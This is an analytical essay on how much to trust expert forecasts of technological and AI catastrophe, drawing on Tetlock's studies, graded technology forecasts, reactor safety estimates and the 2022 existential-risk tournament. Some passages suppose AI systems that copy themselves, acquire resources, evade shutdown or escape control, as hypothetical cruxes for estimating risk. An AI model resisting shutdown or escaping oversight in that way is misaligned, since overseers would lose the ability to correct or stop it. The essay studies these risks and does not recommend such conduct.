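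Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea how likely a disaster at the LHC would be if the safety argument were flawed. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they wanted an argument for any figure that low. This demand is fair, but they had no argument for a higher figure either.

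Still, the overall risk can't exceed the stated risk plus the chance that the argument is flawed, which is about 1 in 1,000 here. A critic who argues for a higher figure has to show that a flaw is more likely than that.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, either. If the work on white dwarfs contained an arithmetic mistake, the Earth would still be safe unless extra dimensions of the right size existed and black holes lost their charge without evaporating. Evidence that black holes don't evaporate would be more worrying. I think a listener should ask critics what kind of flaw they have in mind and estimate the risk for each kind separately. Those estimates are also partly guesswork, but people can argue about them one at a time.

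Another worry is that the formula would rule out almost any action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. This answer is weaker for the LHC, because physicists had described how it might do harm. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper and found that, even if there were a 90 per cent chance that listeners should take the stated risk of one in a billion at face value, the overall risk would be about one in ten million.

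*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry about warnings of AI catastrophe and replies that the probabilities claimed are far from tiny. The formula usually changes such estimates by a smaller factor, and it can lower as well as raise them. Suppose an argument about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it is. An expert whose argument gives a 1 per cent risk should then say 2.9 per cent, and one whose argument gives 99 per cent should say about 91.

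## How often experts have misjudged new technologies

Famous mistakes such as Rutherford's "moonshine" can't show how often confident experts are wrong, because they leave out the forecasts that came true. Since the 1970s, researchers have conducted several studies that include both successes and failures, each grading all its forecasts by the same rule. The share of long-range technology forecasts graded correct ranges from 14 to 76 per cent, partly because some subjects are easier to predict than others and partly because the graders defined "correct" differently.

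### Tetlock's political experts

The largest of these collections is about politics and economics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts over almost 20 years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which rewards giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

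According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15 per cent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of their "sure things" did not. Rounding may explain some of this, since an expert who answered in steps of 10 per cent and thought an event 4 per cent likely would have had to give it zero. But even if every zero meant just under 5 per cent, about three times as many of these events happened as the experts' estimates implied.

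The experts in the project beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but struggled to beat experts from other fields and simple extrapolation from base rates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the summary, common among journalists, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, and neither did access to classified information, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). The better forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes after an essay by Isaiah Berlin, drew on many ideas and looked for evidence against their own views. The worse ones, hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount their own earlier statements required, and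 hedgehogs by only 19 per cent.

Even a listener who knows nothing about AI can use this by asking an expert what evidence last changed their mind and by how much. A sceptic who explains every new result by the limits of language models may be a hedgehog, and so may a pessimist who deduces catastrophe from a single argument about machine goals.

Expertise does improve some forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues reviewed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small.

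### Lists of inventions, graded later

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent had an average rating of at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true, and Albright counted these as accurate. The best forecasts included business computers and satellite television, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

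Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they really expected that many to come true. He points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds as high as 5 to 1 in favour, so anything on the main list should have been more than 83 per cent likely. If he is right, they were far more overconfident than Tetlock's experts. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, so the size of their error is open to dispute.

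*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter rule to a broader sample. The sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded only if its timing error was within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. Those who relied on expert opinion were the best at predicting whether something would happen, while those who used numerical trends were better at predicting when.

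The drop to 14 per cent may not be typical. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel. The success rate was between 33 and 36 per cent whether the forecast looked ahead ten years, between ten and twenty, or more than twenty. The 61 forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, but nearly all of them came from one document, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

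The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published in the 1990s or just after. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each forecast they felt able to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap, with about 80 per cent of computing and communication forecasts correct and less than about half in other fields.

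The forecasters of the 1990s were not necessarily five times as good as those behind the 14 per cent figure, because Kott and Perconti's scoring was lenient in several ways. They counted a technology as available if it existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as an experiment. They also gave partial credit and didn't treat early arrival as an error. On the other hand, they removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which can only have made the forecasts harder to satisfy. Most importantly for anyone worried about surprises, they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted.

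Most of the forecasts in these lists are predictions of change, whereas AI sceptics predict that something won't happen. Wise (1976) compared both kinds of prediction in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. Fewer than half of the American predictions he collected had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, so scepticism about new technology had not been a safe default. He also found that people predicted technologies more accurately than their effects, and claims that AI will be safe or disastrous are predictions about effects.

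All these graders had to leave out forecasts that were too vague to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found the same problem throughout older long-range work. Many public statements about AI safety would also have been too vague for any of these collections.

### A reactor safety estimate and the accidents that followed

Safety engineers have made forecasts that more closely resemble those about AI safety. In 1975 a US government study, WASH-1400, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. Its analysts traced sequences of failures, such as a pipe breaking and then a pump failing to start, and combined the probabilities of the steps. Official reviewers in 1978 could not determine whether the estimate was too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated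 its uncertainty. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The study's rate implies about one core melt over that time, but counts of the actual number differ.

| What counts | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the study's rate |
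|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 8% |
| American reactors only (roughly 5,000 reactor-years) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

There is a good argument for the middle row, because the calculation in the last column assumes that meltdowns are independent, but one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. A critic could instead raise the count by including partial meltdowns at early power plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

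Defenders of the study prefer the last row of the table. The study's analysts modelled two American plants, and nobody had asked them about Soviet reactors like Chernobyl's. Counted that way, the record is compatible with the estimate. But people quoted the figure as evidence that nuclear power in general was safe, and such calculations leave out things like an unfamiliar design or an unexpectedly large wave. The table suggests that the true rate was probably three to five times the estimate, which is a much smaller error than NASA's managers made.

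### AI forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. They could mark a prediction wrong once its date had passed, but couldn't yet grade the later ones. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, but the research group AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison. Even without that comparison, the predictions can't all be nearly right, because some of their dates lie decades apart.

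Shorter-term forecasts about specific tests are easier to grade. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) by the following June. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, and the result was about 50 per cent. Their forecast for a broad test of academic and professional knowledge was also too low. They were slightly too optimistic about the benchmark closest to safety, which measured how well image classifiers resist inputs designed to fool them. They expected about 70 per cent, and the best result was about 67 per cent.

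*AI 2027* erred the other way, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In this scenario, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, AI systems become superhuman in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A note from July 2026, the latest grading available, raises this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take 16 months.

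This is a small error by the standards of the older collections, but the forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario looks much too fast when judged by OpenAI's data on real research work instead of benchmarks, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, however, that the forecasters' newest update, in November, brought their expected dates for powerful AI closer.

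In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had an interest in this result because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well come by 2030, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

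But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who expected too much progress on its questions about 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists several individual forecasts that were too bold. One person had given a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Forecasters have therefore both underestimated and overestimated AI, depending on the group, the year and the measure.

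### Alarms that came to nothing

Failed warnings are harder to judge than failed dismissals. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear arms. No country used one in war during that time. But in 1963 three nuclear powers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so Snow's condition of no agreement was only partly met. A defender could also say that warnings like his helped bring the treaty about.

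The year 2000 computer bug caused little trouble on the day, and those who had warned about it can likewise credit the enormous sums that governments and companies had spent on repairs. In this case, countries can be compared, and those that had spent much less also had few serious failures. That suggests the danger had been exaggerated, though some of those countries also relied less on computers.

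A third case, the 1974 warning about genetic engineering, is a weaker example of a false alarm than it looks. A group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case these produced something dangerous. Laboratories resumed the work under strict rules, which governments relaxed as researchers gained experience. No epidemic followed, but this doesn't prove Berg's group wrong, because they had said only that the risk was unknown, not that an epidemic was likely.

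Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's 2013 study, published through the European Environment Agency, is the closest thing to a record of which alarms proved right or wrong. They checked 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and agreed in only four, including saccharin and food irradiation, that a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. The study can't give an error rate for warnings in general, because its definition of a false alarm left out warnings that no government had acted on, which can also be wrong.

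Mullins's sample allows a rough comparison between gloomy and hopeful forecasters. *The Global 2000 Report*, a US government study from 1980, warned of a more crowded and polluted world. Of its forecasts that Mullins could check, 18 out of 49 (37 per cent) succeeded, compared with 12 out of 32 (38 per cent) in Kahn and Wiener's much more cheerful book. Many of these forecasts were about ordinary quantities such as population, so they don't test whether the report's alarm was justified. Still, the similar success rates give no reason to think that gloomy writers forecast better or worse than cheerful ones.

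Specialists may also have a motive to warn of danger. Tetlock and colleagues expected experts on nuclear proliferation to overstate the risk, because danger makes their subject more important. If those experts did overstate it, they still outperformed the generalists. AI safety researchers have a similar motive, while AI companies have a motive to reassure.

### Which past cases are similar enough?

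Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man is to die this year. He smokes and runs marathons. Death rates for smokers and for marathon runners give different estimates, and the insurer can't tell from the rates alone which to use. The insurer could look only at 60-year-old men who do both, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. This is the reference class problem, in which the estimate depends on which past cases one treats as similar.

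An expert who is 99 per cent confident that AI will be safe belongs to many classes, each with a different track record. About 27 per cent of political experts who called something a sure thing were wrong. Engineers who calculated the risk of a reactor accident are usually criticized for estimates that were too low by a factor of three to five. No one who said that a new technology would not end civilization has been wrong so far, but no one could have survived to record such a mistake. The track record of pessimists also depends on the class chosen. Of the predictions that humanity is about to end, every one whose date has passed has been wrong. Warnings about technologies that their own inventors considered dangerous have a far more mixed record.

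A listener can rule out some classes by asking what skill they test. Kott and Perconti's forecasters did well on computing, but their task was to predict what machines would be able to do, not whether the machines would obey. Even one person can have one of these skills without the other. In 2021 Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of his co-authors wrote, praises it as remarkably accurate. The misses it admits include a capability he underestimated (AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he had expected) and a harm he overestimated (the wave of AI-generated propaganda he had predicted failed to appear).

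Steinhardt's forecasters also underestimated capabilities, but they slightly overestimated robustness. Neither case shows a general pattern, but both are reasons not to trust somebody's view of AI risk just because they predicted the last few benchmarks. Good forecasts of capability are much stronger evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about what it will do.

### What a stated 99 per cent is worth

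Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and gives one main reason. A listener should be less confident than the expert, but using Tetlock's figure directly, which would put the risk at 27 per cent, is too crude. His questions offered three ordinary outcomes, one of which had to happen, whereas there may be no catastrophe even if the expert's reason for expecting safety is wrong.

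The formula from the collider debate separates the two steps. Let *q* be the chance that the expert's reason is wrong and *r* the risk of catastrophe if it is. If the stated 1 per cent is the risk when the reason is right, the total risk is:

1% × (1 − *q*) + *r* × *q*

The collections of graded forecasts offer some guidance about *q*. Tetlock's experts were wrong 15 to 27 per cent of the time when they were nearly certain. Kahn and Wiener's record would put the figure above 50 per cent, but Kahn and Wiener were trying to date radical inventions and may not have meant their 90 to 95 per cent literally. The figure could be much lower if the expert's reason is a detailed calculation that others have checked. If the expert puts the chance of error at 1 per cent, but has understated it by as much as the reactor analysts seem to have understated theirs, the real chance is about 3 to 5 per cent.

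| Chance that the reason is wrong (*q*) | Probability of safety if *r* is 10% | Probability of safety if *r* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| 15% | 97.7% | 91.7% |
| 27% | 96.6% | 85.8% |

The record therefore supports lowering a bare 99 per cent to between about 86 and 98.5 per cent, which raises the risk from 1 per cent to between 1.5 and 14 per cent. The listener should also ask what period the 99 per cent covers. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, and a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to 63 per cent over a century.

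The same discount should apply to a pessimist who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe. If there is a 27 per cent chance that the pessimist's reason is wrong, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe falls from 99 to 75 per cent. This drop is bigger than any in the table only because the calculation assumes that the world is fairly safe when the pessimist's argument fails. If the risk in that case is 50 per cent, the pessimist's figure falls to 86 per cent, the same as the optimist's.

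Both calculations depend a good deal on *r*, which is how dangerous powerful AI would be if a particular argument about it turned out to be wrong. None of the collections can supply that figure, because they only show how often experts' predictions fail. An expert with a fallback argument has a reason to put *r* low, but one without a fallback can only guess, and the listener should ask for that guess before deciding whether to treat 99 per cent as 98 or 86.

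## The existential risk tournament of 2022 and the search for the source of disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, offered prizes to experts and superforecasters for debating the greatest dangers to humanity. Four months of debate left the two groups about as far apart on AI as before. The Institute has since tried to find out why by bringing smaller groups together for longer and grading the tournament's early forecasts. The people who disagreed most about the risk of extinction agreed that powerful AI was coming.

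### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on the risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's forecasts and reasons.

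According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, the organizers rewarded participants on distant questions for predicting the two groups' median forecasts. This tests whether participants understand the other side, but not whether they are right about AI.

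In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. As a rough estimate from these medians, the experts thought about a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters a little under a fifth. The similarity of these fractions suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill on that scale at all.

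The experts and superforecasters could earn money by persuading each other, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group substantially changed the other's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander describes this as a failure of the original plan, which was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at shared estimates. He suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them while also forecasting a dozen other things. One participant complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning.

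### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Institute tested these explanations in a second project in April and May 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organizers called the other eleven participants "concerned" and expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group, and the organizers found others through a wider search for AI safety researchers.

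In the tournament, existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median risk by 2100, at the start | Median at the end | Lowest and highest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

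The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The sceptics also differed widely among themselves. The most worried sceptic's estimate was 20,000 times as high as the least worried sceptic's, and close to the lowest estimate in the other group.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant for 31 hours. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Pairs from opposite groups also held video calls every two weeks, in which each person tried to summarize the other's view. A lack of exposure to the arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the sceptics' low estimates.

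Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth did so because some of the danger now seemed more likely to take the form of an AI takeover than an existential catastrophe. Only one cited something like a better understanding of the evidence, in this case about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

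In a survey afterwards, each group summarised most of the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important argument. The first item on the concerned group's own list was that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

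### How to calculate what a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organizers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions about future events. They asked everyone how likely each event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

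In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7 per cent, because the two possibilities must average out to what she believes now:

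(0.35 × 28) + (0.65 × 15.7) = 20

The value of the crux to Alice is the amount of uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for somebody who is certain and highest at 50 per cent. For a probability *p* it is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀ (1 − *p*)

Alice's entropy is now 0.2173. It will be 0.2575 if the AI copies itself and 0.1887 if it doesn't, so she expects it to be:

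(0.35 × 0.2575) + (0.65 × 0.1887) = 0.2128

The crux is therefore worth 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. That is about 2 per cent of what Alice would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The share is small, but the answer would raise her estimate of the risk by 8 percentage points or lower it by more than 4, and few of the project's real questions did better.

A second measure estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. In a perfect case, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ only because one gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and the other 44 per cent, so they will agree almost completely by 2030, when they know whether it happened.

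### The best cruxes closed very little of the gap

None of the real questions came close to that. The table gives each group's median answers for some of the best ones. The middle columns show how much uncertainty learning the answer to each question would remove, as a share of what an oracle could remove.

| Event by 2030 | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
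|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 40% | 0.2% |
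| Experts accept a solution in principle to the problem of aligning AI | 1.51% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Leading superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 25% | 0.75% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the first of these questions to bring the groups closest together. It was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will find that an advanced system can do all three things outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. They thought no single near-term question would explain more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement.

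The sceptics gave this finding a 1 per cent chance, and the concerned group gave it 25 per cent. But even if both groups agreed that it had happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent. This is the opposite of the perfect case above. Most of the disagreement is about what such an AI would lead to, so the two groups could see the same evidence and still disagree widely.

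Some of the other questions would close most of the gap, but only if they were answered a particular way. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its own forecast to 6 per cent. The group gave this a 20 per cent chance. Otherwise, its forecast would rise to about 32 per cent, further from the sceptics' than before.

Nothing on the list would raise the median sceptic's estimate much above 1 per cent, while the concerned group's estimate would fall to 2 per cent if somebody solved the alignment problem in principle. The two changes are similar in proportion, a tenfold rise and a roughly twelvefold fall, but the sceptics' change is much smaller in percentage points, which can make them look stubborn. The concerned group would choose the experts who decided whether the solution worked.

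People who are very confident that a risk is low cannot consistently think a crux is likely to raise their estimate much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The small numbers in the table therefore partly reflect the sceptics' low starting estimates. The organizers also never asked what people would believe if several alarming events happened together, which could change their estimates much more than any single event.

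Several subjects that come up often in public debate had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year until 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. At least by the participants' own account, newspaper readers who follow these stories to learn which side is right are watching the wrong indicators. The best crux for the concerned group was whether AI would bring explosive economic growth, but that question stays open until 2070.

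### When people watch their own side

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would worry if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all if safety researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would change its view somewhat if superforecasters changed theirs, but much more if safety researchers did.

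Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible for each person, but it means a listener shouldn't treat the views of members of either group as independent evidence.

Where people work may also matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than those at leading AI companies that AI would soon improve itself at an explosive rate. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

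### Agreement about arrival

The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. Expert B from the first section, who is calm because they expect no powerful AI, would therefore have disagreed with most of these sceptics, who thought that it would come and that people would survive the century anyway.

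The sceptics argued that extinction would need many separate things to go wrong, that killing every last human is hard, that nobody has shown that AI would want to, and that people will probably learn to control it. Some added that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction would come only after 2100. If one of these reasons fails, the others mostly still apply. For example, a hostile AI would still find it difficult to kill everyone. The sceptics' agreement is therefore less fragile than the agreement between A and B.

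The groups did disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics apparently thought centuries would pass between AI becoming able to do nearly all mental work and this displacement. Some pointed out that AI would also need physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. But the Forecasting Research Institute still can't fully explain the length of this gap. Someone looking for the weak point in the sceptics' case could start by asking what their estimate of existential risk would be if the displacement came in 2045.

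The two groups gave much closer answers when the organizers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median answers were 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics. This question covered a longer period and a different set of outcomes from the earlier one, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed to the agreement.

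A rough calculation suggests that both matter. If a 30 per cent risk built up at a constant rate over a thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7 per cent. That is more than 20 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent for existential catastrophe, so they must also have been thinking of lesser harms, or expecting the danger to come late.

The two groups were closer on policy than their forecasts would lead a reader to expect. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. Anyone who cites the sceptics' median as a reason to do nothing is therefore drawing a conclusion that some of the sceptics rejected.

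### Who has to prove what

Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

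Another reader of the Institute's summary attributed the concerned group's long chains of argument to the burden of proof. Humanity has never built a machine that could exterminate it, so sceptics can point to the record, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and thought that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a strong sign that its argument was weak.

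The appeal to precedent depends on which precedent one picks, which is the reference class problem again. The experts' failure to persuade the superforecasters counts against both groups, since the superforecasters also had every chance to persuade the experts and couldn't.

Each group thought it was the other's outcome that needed a long chain of events. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with an 18 per cent chance. If the four are independent, the risk is about 0.1 per cent, which is close to the sceptics' median. But an AI that escapes control may also be good at defeating whatever people do next. If the first failure raises the chance of each of the others to 50 per cent, the risk is about 2.3 per cent.

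Now suppose that survival requires four things to go right, each with a 93 per cent chance. If they are independent, the risk of catastrophe is about 25 per cent, which was the concerned group's starting figure. But they may not be independent, since a society that makes AI obedient may also be good at regulating it. If the four always succeed or fail together, the risk is only 7 per cent. So a listener should ask both sides how many steps their argument has, and how likely the later steps are once the first has happened.

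### The grading of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the AI questions concerned benchmarks. The figures below, from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

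| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on the same fast improvement in language models, and somebody who missed that trend would have missed every question. Together, the results may therefore be worth little more than a single result,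 which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

The superforecasters did better on other questions, and over all 38 questions the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was small and not statistically significant. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which matters for how to combine opinions (see "The survey of 1,580 AI researchers and the rules for combining their answers").

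The Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers, so siding with the better forecasters wouldn't settle the argument about extinction. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, many of them had nothing to do with AI, and a weak connection would be hard to detect among 169 people.

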